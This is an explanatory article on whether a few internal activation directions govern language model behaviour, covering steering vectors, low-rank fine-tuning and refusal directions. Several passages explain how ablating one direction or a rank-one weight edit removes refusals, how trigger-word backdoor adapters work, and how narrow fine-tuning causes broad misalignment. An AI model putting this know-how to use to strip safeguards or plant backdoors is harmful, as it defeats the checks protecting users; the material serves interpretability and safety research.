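# Whether a few internal directions span the ways language model behaviour can vary

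## What it means for a few directions to span behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. As it runs, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. Since the early 2020s, researchers have found that they can change a model's behaviour by editing its activations. In the best-known case, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can also shift behaviour broadly while adjusting very few parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

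Results of this kind suggest the broader conjecture that a handful of directions together account for most of the ways a model's behaviour can vary, including most of the ways it goes wrong. Testing this conjecture requires a little linear algebra and being clear about what "dimension" means, since the word has at least four meanings in this literature.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token and updates it through a stack of layers, each made of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every block reads from it through a linear projection and adds its own output back. With h for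 the vector of one token at the start of layer l, the update is

h̃⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁾ + Attn⁽ˡ⁾(h⁽ˡ⁾ of this and all earlier tokens)

h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = h̃⁽ˡ⁾ + MLP⁽ˡ⁾(h̃⁽ˡ⁾)

so the vector at any depth equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The two formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this as a tolerable simplification, because neighbouring weights can absorb most of the step and the remainder only reweights what each block contributes.

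A direction is a unit vector r̂ in this space, and the component of an activation h along it is the number r̂ᵀh. A direction usually mixes many coordinates of the stream rather than lining up with one. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that some coordinates stand out in trained models, and provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm. This corrected a 2021 argument by Elhage and colleagues that the coordinates are arbitrary, since one could rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. Steering does not depend on whether some coordinates stand out, because a steering direction can point anywhere.

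Several directions span a subspace, which contains every vector that one can build by adding scaled copies of them. Its dimension is the smallest number of these directions needed to span it.

### Adding a direction and removing it

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract averages. One runs the model on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that do not, and takes

r = mean(h, with the behaviour) − mean(h, without it)

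This is the difference-in-means direction, though strictly it is a vector, whose length is the distance between the two averages. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a candidate vector at every layer and token position after the instruction, then kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts.

Steering by addition shifts every activation by the same vector, scaled by a coefficient α:

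h′ = h + αr

Directional ablation subtracts from h its projection on the direction:

h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh

A two-dimensional example shows how adding a direction differs from ablating it. Take h = (2, 1) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along r̂ is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding 3r̂ gives (3.8, 3.4), whose component is 5. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component is zero, and leaves the part of h perpendicular to r̂ unchanged. Addition therefore moves every input by the same amount, while ablation moves each input by the size of its own component along r̂. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer but ablated at every layer and token position, because a later block could otherwise write the component back in.

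Both operations extend to subspaces. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, stack k directions as the rows of a matrix V and write

h′ = h + Vᵀα for addition, where α now holds k coefficients

h′ = (I − P)h for ablation, where P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)†V

The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which corrects for overlap when the directions are not perpendicular. In their reading, successful addition shows that the directions suffice to produce a behaviour, and successful ablation is evidence that the behaviour needs them, though a direction can pass one test and fail the other.

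### Changing weights along one direction

Ablation has an exact counterpart in the model's weights. If one replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream by W − r̂r̂ᵀW, the model can no longer write along r̂ at all. Fine-tuning reaches its weight changes by training instead, and the form that matters most here is the low-rank update, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheap. They freeze the original matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices B and A beside it, so that an input x gives

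y = W₀x + BAx

At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ, so the added term is b(aᵀx). Since aᵀx is a single number, the update can only move the output along b, and the input x determines how far and with which sign.

Unlike a fixed steering vector, a rank-one update depends on the input, and this dependence can be sharp. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained rank-one adapters as backdoors, each meant to produce a set phrase only after its own trigger word, such as "Norway" or "violin". The adapters fired on 97.7% of new prompts that contained the trigger and on 2.0% of ordinary control sentences.

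A rank-one update is confined to b only at the output of the matrix it changes, and that output may not be the residual stream. In the backdoor adapters, b lies inside the MLP, and its effect reaches the stream only through that block's output matrix. Later blocks respond nonlinearly to the shifted vector, so their own contributions may change in many other directions.

### Four things called dimension

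When someone reports that a behaviour is "low-dimensional", the number behind the claim may come from any of four measurements.

The size of a weight change can be measured by its number of trainable parameters or by its rank, and the two can be very different. A rank-one update to a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 has 24,576 trainable parameters but changes the matrix's output along only one direction. *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) shows that far fewer parameters can be enough once the directions are fixed. A rank-one adapter spread across a whole model had 2,523,136 trainable parameters. When its learned directions were frozen and only 196 scaling coefficients were retrained, accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning tasks stayed comparable, averaging 88.7%. This doesn't mean that the tasks need only 196 parameters, because the full training run had to find the directions first.

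**The principal components of a set of activations.** Here one collects vectors, subtracts their mean, and asks along how many perpendicular axes they spread. The eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix give the variance along each axis, and the participation ratio turns them into an effective dimension:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Suppose the eigenvalues are 7, 2 and 1. The square of their sum is 100 and the sum of their squares is 54, so the ratio is 100/54, or about 1.85. The first axis carries 70% of the variance. Three equal eigenvalues would give a ratio of exactly 3. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the ratio as a soft count. A tiny extra eigenvalue raises the rank by one but hardly changes the ratio, which can never exceed the rank.

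Small samples push this number down. Any k vectors, once centred, span at most k − 1 dimensions, because they sum to zero and the last is fixed by the rest. Two steering vectors always look one-dimensional after centring. Ten perpendicular vectors of equal length, a set with no shared structure whatever, have a participation ratio of exactly 9. So a value of 8 for ten behaviours would be no sign of a common core, whereas a value of 2 would be worth explaining. With larger samples the bias persists. Chun and colleagues derive, under fairly mild conditions, the approximation

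1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/samples + 1/neurons + 1/PR(true)

Every coordinate in a language model can be recorded, so the formula's middle term hardly matters. A hundred prompts from a cloud whose true ratio is 100 would then give an estimate of about 50. Chun and colleagues confirmed this underestimation on Llama 3 with sentences in nine languages, where the uncorrected estimate from a tenth of the sentences was much too low. A low count can therefore be interpreted only against a baseline, such as the count for the same number of random vectors.

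**Steering dimensionality** is the smallest number of directions needed to both induce and suppress a behaviour reliably. In the operational definition Wang, Miehling and colleagues use, control should improve, or at least not worsen, as one adds directions up to some number t, and should then level off. They count an attempt as successful only if the text stays coherent, since an intervention that makes the text incoherent also stops the model from refusing.

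**The number of independent factors among measured behaviours** is the smallest number of hidden variables that would reproduce the correlations between behaviour scores. Researchers estimate it by scoring many models, or many versions of one model, on many behaviours, without examining the models' internals. If flattery, agreement with false claims and backing down under pushback always rise and fall together, a single factor describes all three. The number depends on which behaviours and models are scored.

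None of these numbers determines another. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 updates to one layer of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They examined the vectors that each update added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage on the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along one line, although a rank-64 update can add vectors in up to 64 independent directions. Conversely, a rank-one change in an early layer can alter later activations along many directions.

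Principal components are no better a guide to control. Variance measures how much activations differ between prompts, and most of that difference may concern topic or language. In the worked example, the axis with eigenvalue 1 could be the one that governs refusal, even though it carries a tenth of the variance. The participation ratio also does not track how widely a model's answers vary. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on insecure code, which produces emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training. The models' questionnaire answers then varied 37% to 112% more between assigned personas. In the one model whose activations they examined, the participation ratio across persona prompts fell by 10.5% at the final layer and by much less across most layers. This result comes from a single training run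 per condition, but it shows that the two quantities can move in opposite directions. The ratio also ignores any shift common to all the vectors, so it would stay the same if every persona moved equally far towards malice.

Behavioural factors can also differ from steering directions. Two behaviours may have perpendicular directions and still appear together in every model tested, because the same training data encourages both. Factor analysis of their scores would then yield one factor, even though an operator could change either behaviour alone.

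### One direction per behaviour, or a few for all

Even perfect steering results for individual behaviours would leave open the conjecture that a few directions span them all. Suppose that each of ten behaviours has one direction that controls it. If the ten directions are perpendicular, they span ten dimensions, and an operator needs ten coefficients. If they all lie in one plane, each is a combination of the same two vectors, and two coefficients are enough to control all ten behaviours. A residual stream with 4,096 entries has room for 4,096 perpendicular directions, so successes with refusal, flattery and some third trait support the claim that each behaviour has one direction, but not the claim that a few directions serve for everything.

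The reverse implication also fails. A small shared subspace might cover all ten behaviours even if some of them need two or more of its dimensions at once, as features arranged in a circle do.

If ten behaviours depend on only two coefficients, nobody can set all ten independently. A change that makes the model flatter users less will also change any other behaviour that has a component along the same vector. Separate directions would make it easier to correct one fault without affecting the rest, but harder to guard against many faults with few controls.

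Counting every direction that experiments find can greatly overstate the number needed to cover a behaviour, which is the size of the smallest set that works. Wang, Engels and colleagues retrained a steering vector for the same task from different random seeds and got vectors that pointed in quite different directions. Five such vectors may span five dimensions, even though any one of them is enough for the task.

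### Actuators

In control engineering, an actuator is a part, such as a valve or a motor, through which a controller acts on a machine. The counterpart in a language model is any internal setting that an operator can change to alter behaviour, such as the coefficient on a steering vector, whether to ablate a subspace, or the scale of a rank-one weight update. The conjecture about directions then becomes a practical question of how many actuators an operator would need to cover the main ways a model goes wrong.

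If only a few directions span behaviour, an engineer could study each one thoroughly, learn its side effects, and keep it within a safe range. A new failure would often be a new mixture of known components, and resetting a few coefficients might correct it without retraining. An attacker with access to the weights would benefit too, because there would be only a few directions to disable. In the refusal result, for example, a rank-one edit to the weights was enough to switch refusal off.

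If instead each failure has its own direction, each has to be corrected separately. Finding a direction by difference in means requires examples of the behaviour, so someone must first have seen the failure, or imagined it well enough to write prompts that provoke it. Failures that nobody has yet thought to look for would have no known direction to correct them with.

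## Fine-tuning with very few parameters

Fine-tuning supplies some of the smallest known controls over a language model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers in a model with 7.6 billion parameters and reached 91% on a test of school mathematics. Results like this can give the impression that a few settings could govern most of what a model does. They grew out of earlier attempts to explain why a few thousand examples are enough to fine-tune a network with hundreds of millions of weights.

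### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argued that the fine-tuning problem is far smaller than the model. To measure its size they used a method that Li and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Call the D pretrained weights θ₀. One draws a random linear map P from a space of d dimensions into the space of all the weights, freezes it, and trains only the d numbers in a vector z:

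θ = θ₀ + P(z)

At z = 0 this is the pretrained model. The intrinsic dimension, written d₉₀, is the smallest d at which training reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the threshold is 76.5%. Researchers find d₉₀ by repeating the training with different values of d.

Aghajanyan and colleagues applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two families of early language models, on tasks that involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, reached the 90% bar with 207 trained numbers on MRPC (3,700 sentence pairs) and 774 on QQP (363,000 question pairs). The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 on MRPC and 8,030 on QQP. As they pretrained a RoBERTa from scratch, d₉₀ fell steadily for every task they tracked, and it was consistently higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. Larger models tended to need fewer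 numbers. The 90% bar is lenient for a yes-or-no task, where guessing gets at least half the answers right, but a few hundred numbers is still very few compared with 355 million weights.

The directions in P were random, and a random 207-dimensional slice can be expected to hit a good solution only if good solutions fill nearly all the other dimensions. Similarly, a random straight line through a room will almost certainly miss a given thread but will cross a given wall if both are long enough. A low intrinsic dimension therefore means that a task puts few constraints on the weights. It does not identify 207 special directions for the task.

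Training the weights a model depends on most can work worse than training weights chosen at random. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) studied single weights whose removal wrecks a model. Zeroing them in OLMo-1B, a small open model, raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) more than 3,600-fold. Training only the 100 to 8,192 largest such weights lowered accuracy on four-choice science questions from 61% to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 random positions in the same layers instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, and a rank-8 update to those layers raised it to 69%.

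### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

LoRA learns its directions during training instead of drawing them at random. This requires more parameters, because its two thin matrices are as long as the model is wide. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, Morris and colleagues report a minimum of about 3 million trained parameters, even at rank one.

A later method, LoRA-XS, takes the directions from the frozen matrix itself. Any matrix W has a singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the gain from each input direction to its output direction. LoRA-XS keeps only the r pairs with the largest gains and trains a small r × r matrix R between them:

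W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

Even at r = 1, this takes one number per matrix, so a Llama 3 model with 80 layers and seven adapted matrices per layer would need 560 numbers.

Morris and colleagues removed this minimum with TinyLoRA, which builds R from random matrices that stay fixed:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The method computes U, Σ and V from the pretrained weights, draws the r × r matrices P₁ to Pᵤ at random, and freezes them all. Training adjusts only the u numbers in v. Several or all of the weight matrices can share the same v, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number. The main experiments use r = 2 because larger values made performance worse.

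Suppose r = 2, the two leading gains are 10 and 4, and the only random matrix, P, happens to swap its two inputs. The frozen matrix turns an input with components (1, 2) along the leading input directions into an output with components (10, 8) along the leading output directions. With v = 0.1, the matrix R = vP turns (1, 2) into (0.2, 0.1), and the gains turn this into (2, 0.4). Adding this shift to the frozen output gives the adapted output, (12, 8.4). Changing v can make the shift larger, smaller or negative, but the ratio of its two components stays fixed.

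With TinyLoRA, a few trained numbers can move a model along many directions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, has 28 layers. Adapting seven matrices in each layer lets 13 shared numbers change 196 matrices at once, and the change to each matrix can alter its output along two directions of its own.

### What the small updates achieved

The model was trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school word problems. It wrote four solutions to each problem, a program scored them by checking the final answers, and the update made the higher-scoring solutions more probable. Accuracy was 76% before training. Training a single parameter raised it by about 4 points, training 13 raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

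That starting point is open to doubt. Elsewhere in the paper, Morris and colleagues list the same model, before this training, at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure they took from another group's evaluation. Measured from 88.2%, training 13 parameters adds less than 4 points instead of 15. The two baselines could differ because of the prompt or answer format, in which case part of the larger gain may come from the model learning the format.

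Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Morris and colleagues also trained on 8,523 of the most difficult problems in a larger mathematics collection and tested on six benchmarks, with these percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
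| Minerva | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME24 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC23 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 numbers recovered about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 recovered 87%. The share varied widely between tests. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, training 13 numbers recovered only 1.4 of the 12.9 points gained with full fine-tuning. Other models needed more numbers. With 196, a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for mathematics gained 6.5 points on average, against 22.3 with full fine-tuning. With 16, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen gained 4.4 of 15.3 points.

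Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, did much worse than reinforcement learning at this scale. On GSM8K it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that this is because supervised fine-tuning has to learn the wording and layout of each solution along with its reasoning, since the training objective gives every token equal weight. In reinforcement learning, the reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and features of the text unrelated to correctness average out over many attempts.

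### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained many numbers but only one direction per layer, whereas TinyLoRA spreads a few numbers over many directions. They froze the original weights and trained one steering vector per layer, which the model adds to the residual stream at the end of that layer for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B this comes to 32 vectors of 4,096 entries, or 131,072 numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct answer inside a marked box and 0 for anything else.

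Sinii and colleagues compared steering vectors with full fine-tuning on four models and two datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. When training and test problems came from the same dataset, the steering vectors scored higher in one of the eight comparisons, tied in one and scored 1.6 to 6.6 points lower in six. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.1% to 70.4% on GSM8K with steering vectors and to 76.5% with full fine-tuning. Its starting score was probably so low more because it left out the box around its answers than because it was bad at arithmetic. A rank-4 LoRA still ended 1 to 3 points below full fine-tuning in seven of the eight comparisons, although Sinii and colleagues write that LoRA closes the remaining gap.

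*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same group, examines what such a vector does by training a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model. Since no layer comes after it, this vector can only change which tokens the model favours, and it mainly made the answer begin with "To". Appending "To" to each prompt, with no vector, raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the favoured word was "Step", and the last-layer vector helped much less.

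Vectors at earlier layers did more than promote an opening word. The one at the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model also made words about procedure more likely, such as "calculations" where the model would otherwise have written "solution", and it worked mostly through the MLP of the final layer. When the effect of an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at that layer, so even one skill had no single direction that ran through the whole network.

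### What 208 bits can hold

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, enough for 26 letters of plain text. Such an update is too small to hold a body of mathematical facts or methods that the model lacks. It can only select one of 2²⁰⁸ possible changes to a network that already contains almost everything the task requires. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge may already be in the weights, so that training only has to change the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer.

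The "To" experiment supports this reading, because one added word contains no mathematics. Differences between model families also support it. Morris and colleagues found that Llama 3 models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen2.5 models to reach the same performance, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five. They cite Wu and colleagues (2025), whose work suggests that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If the number of parameters needed depends so heavily on what the model already knows, then the figure of 13 partly reflects Qwen's existing knowledge of mathematics.

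However, the case for elicitation (bringing out an ability that is already there) has a weak step. In 2025, Sinii and colleagues found that steering vectors alone could produce reasoning skills, and concluded that these skills exist before training. They assumed that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. But later layers respond nonlinearly to what the vector adds, so the vector might also combine existing computations in ways the original model never does. Counting the bits in an update does not rule this out, because it only limits how much information the update contains. A very small update can still cause a large change in behaviour, just as a single bit can decide which of two programs a computer runs.

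The approach also extends beyond mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied TinyLoRA to Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and the translation of questions into database queries. For each domain, they first trained an ordinary rank-64 LoRA as a teacher, then trained a TinyLoRA student with 3,984 numbers to imitate the teacher on the student's own outputs, and rounded each number to one of five levels. The compressed updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, at most about one kilobyte, and kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. These updates are 16 to 38 times the 208-bit budget, but still too small to store much programming knowledge. Training the small update directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, gave clearly worse results, so finding the update took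 more than its compressed size would suggest.

In all of these tasks, a program can check the answer and the pretrained model has relevant experience. Researchers disagree about how far low-rank training can replace full fine-tuning in general. Morris and colleagues cite *LoRA Without Regret*, by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), for the finding that LoRA can match full fine-tuning even at rank one. They also cite work arguing that LoRA changes models only superficially, including a paper by Shuttleworth and colleagues that calls the equivalence of the two methods an illusion. Morris and colleagues' own supervised runs worked best with at least a million trained parameters, as one would expect if imitating text requires a model to store more of it.

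If a harmful pattern of behaviour is already latent in a model, an update of a few hundred bits might be enough to select it. Rank-one adapters can indeed cause broad misalignment.

### From one task to many

The discussion so far concerns the update for one task. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) uses a large collection of models to examine whether the updates for many tasks share a small set of directions. Its main evidence on language models comes from 500 LoRA adapters for the open model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different instruction task.

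For each layer, they take the thin LoRA matrix from every adapter, place all 500 side by side, subtract an average, and compute the singular value decomposition of the result. They then keep enough of the leading directions to reach a chosen share of the variance. In every layer, most of the variance lay in 16 or fewer directions, with a long tail of smaller ones. That is far fewer than the roughly 500 dimensions that 500 unrelated columns would span.

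They tested the subspace by projecting adapters onto it and running the model with the projected adapters. They report that performance held up whether or not a task had contributed to the subspace, while adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did far worse. The losses are easier to see in their image models. Projecting vision transformers onto 16 dimensions lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 94.1% for models that had helped define the subspace, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for models that had not. With a subspace built from only five convolutional networks, accuracy at recognising pet breeds fell from 93.5% to 83.8%.

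Each layer has its own 16 directions, so the model has more than 16 controls in total. Each adapter also keeps its own table of coefficients for combining the directions, and a thin matrix with r columns needs 16r coefficients per task. Kaushik and colleagues report that their version of the 500 adapters takes up a nineteenth of the original space, which is still about as much as 26 complete adapters.

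Part of the overlap could also come from a common starting point. LoRA training normally begins with one thin matrix set to zero and the other filled with random numbers. If all the adapters in a collection started from the same random numbers and moved only a little, they would share those directions even if their tasks had nothing in common. Subtracting one average column from the whole stack would not remove these directions. Comparing adapters trained from different random seeds would show how much of the subspace comes from the tasks.

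A further test is to freeze the shared directions and train only the coefficients on a new task. Kaushik and colleagues did this with RoBERTa-Base on six language-understanding tasks, computing the directions for each task from the others. Their method averaged 84.0%, against 83.7% for ordinary LoRA. This is a good result, but Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that RoBERTa can learn such tasks fairly well even along random directions. Measuring how much the shared directions add would require a comparison with the same number of random ones.

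The number of random directions needed for many tasks depends on whether a single setting of their coefficients must handle every task at once. In RoBERTa-Large, QQP requires 774 random directions and MRPC requires 207. A fixed set of 774 should be enough for both if an operator resets the coefficients when switching tasks. A single setting that handles both must meet both sets of constraints, which by the same geometry could take up to 981 directions, or fewer if the constraints overlap. Correcting one fault at a time may therefore need far fewer controls than preventing all of them together.

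The experiments by Zhu and colleagues come close to a direct test of shared controls. They used the same frozen random matrices in all four domains, so each domain had the same 3,984 controls with different settings. That is far fewer than the model's 4 billion weights, but still a large number for an operator who hopes to understand each control. Four settings are too few to show whether a much smaller set of controls would be enough, because any four vectors span at most four dimensions. Testing each student on the other domains was more informative. The student trained on mathematics had a guaranteed minimum accuracy above the original model's score in all three other domains, by as much as 25.9 points in general knowledge. The student trained on database queries had a guaranteed minimum in mathematics 4 points below the original model's score. The updates evidently change some things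 that matter to several tasks, but a setting that works for one task cannot simply replace the settings for the others.

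## How many directions control refusal

Researchers have tested the one-direction claim most thoroughly on refusal, and their counts range from one direction to more than five. The counts differ partly because some studies count the directions that would each work alone, while others count those an operator must use together. The word "refusal" also covers anything from declining to help with a crime to admitting that a question makes no sense.

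### The one-direction claim

Arditi and colleagues based the original claim on chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They tested whether refusal depends on the direction by ablating it on 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the models normally refused. They tested whether the direction is enough to cause refusal by adding it on 100 harmless requests. Both tests supported the claim. For example, adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

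The yoga reply contains a safety reason as well as a refusal. This fits how Arditi and colleagues found the direction, since the harmful and harmless requests they compared differ in harmfulness as well as in the response they get. Models also decline requests for other reasons, such as missing information or a task they cannot do, which these experiments did not cover. The experiments also did not show that the direction is unique, because other directions might pass the same two tests.

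The claim does not hold for every newer model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested several directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The test requests were varied and had not been used to find the directions. No direction removed more than a small share of refusals while the text stayed coherent. One seemed to work much better, but only because the model's output had become incoherent.

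### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for further directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They required that adding more of a direction should steadily raise the probability of refusal, and that ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. They then searched for whole regions in which every direction meets both requirements.

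They call such a region a concept cone. Given n perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to bₙ, the cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

A cone is much smaller than the subspace its vectors span, because their coefficients can't be negative. In two dimensions the cone is the wedge between b₁ and b₂, which is a quarter of the plane, and in five dimensions it fills only 1/32 of the subspace. The rest of the subspace includes −b₁, which should weaken refusal, and mixtures such as b₁ − b₂, whose parts may cancel.

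Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, and the weakest of these controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions grew. The decline was slower in the larger Qwen models, which have wider residual streams (5,120 entries at 14 billion parameters, against 1,536 at 1.5 billion). In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

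Perpendicular directions do not necessarily act separately. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Removing one leaves the other's component untouched at that point in the network, but later blocks respond nonlinearly and couple the two. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer l under study,

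cos(h⁽ˡ⁾, u) = cos(h⁽ˡ⁾ with v ablated, u)

cos(h⁽ˡ⁾, v) = cos(h⁽ˡ⁾ with u ablated, v)

In practice, training can only make the two sides nearly equal. Several directions came close to this condition and still controlled refusal. Directions found later in the search had weaker effects, but these were still well above those of random vectors. Ablating several of these directions together had more effect than ablating one, whereas combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no gain. This contrast is the best evidence that separate mechanisms contribute to refusal. However, Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they trained every direction towards the same target responses, so the search may have missed more distinct mechanisms.

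A cone can have more dimensions than an operator needs controls. Suppose a model refuses whenever three independent signals add up to more than 5, and a harmful request produces 2 of each, totalling 6. Removing any one signal leaves 4, and the model answers. Adding 6 to any one of them makes the model refuse a harmless request. An experimenter would find three directions that each pass both of Arditi and colleagues' tests, even though one coefficient would be enough to control refusal. The real signals are evidently less equal, since some of the independent directions have much weaker effects than others.

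### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) examined whether refusals with different causes share a direction. They divided refusals into 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that the model cannot properly answer because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed its abilities or treat it as a person. The last is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous. For each category, they computed a difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

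In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine of 0.92, while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise cannot explain the differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

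The middling cosines are weak evidence that all refusals have something in common, because ten of the 11 directions subtract the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the ten category averages and the harmless average were all equally far apart, every pair of these ten directions would have a cosine of exactly 0.5, because any three of the averages would form an equilateral triangle. Centring the directions removes the effect of this common baseline. The published cosines then imply a participation ratio of about 4.3, compared with 10 for 11 directions with no grouping, so the categories do cluster. In their own analysis, Joad and colleagues found two groups, roughly safety and policy in one and unanswerable requests in the other.

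Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and format within each set. Each set contains a request for something unknowable, such as a fact about an invented person, a request for something harmful, and a separate answerable counterpart to each, so the two refusal directions don't share a baseline. In all six models tested (three chat models and a further-trained version of each), the two directions had a peak cosine of 0.70 to 0.79. The line halfway between them accounts for 85% to 90% of each direction's squared length, compared with 50% if they were perpendicular.

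A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the model's activations also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that a mechanism common to both kinds first triggers the refusal, and that later layers specify the grounds.

### One knob, several styles

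Joad and colleagues next added each of their 11 directions while the model answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests raised Llama's refusals to only 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones, and barely changed Qwen's.

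At such high strengths, nearly any effective direction would give the same result because refusal rates cannot exceed 100%, so the milder settings are more informative. Some directions are more potent than others. At the same moderate strength, the direction for professional advice made Gemma refuse 82% of harmless prompts, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 38%. The directions look much more alike when they are matched by over-refusal instead of strength. When each made the model refuse 66% of harmless prompts, the crime direction made it refuse 98% of harmful prompts, and the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it refuse 100%.

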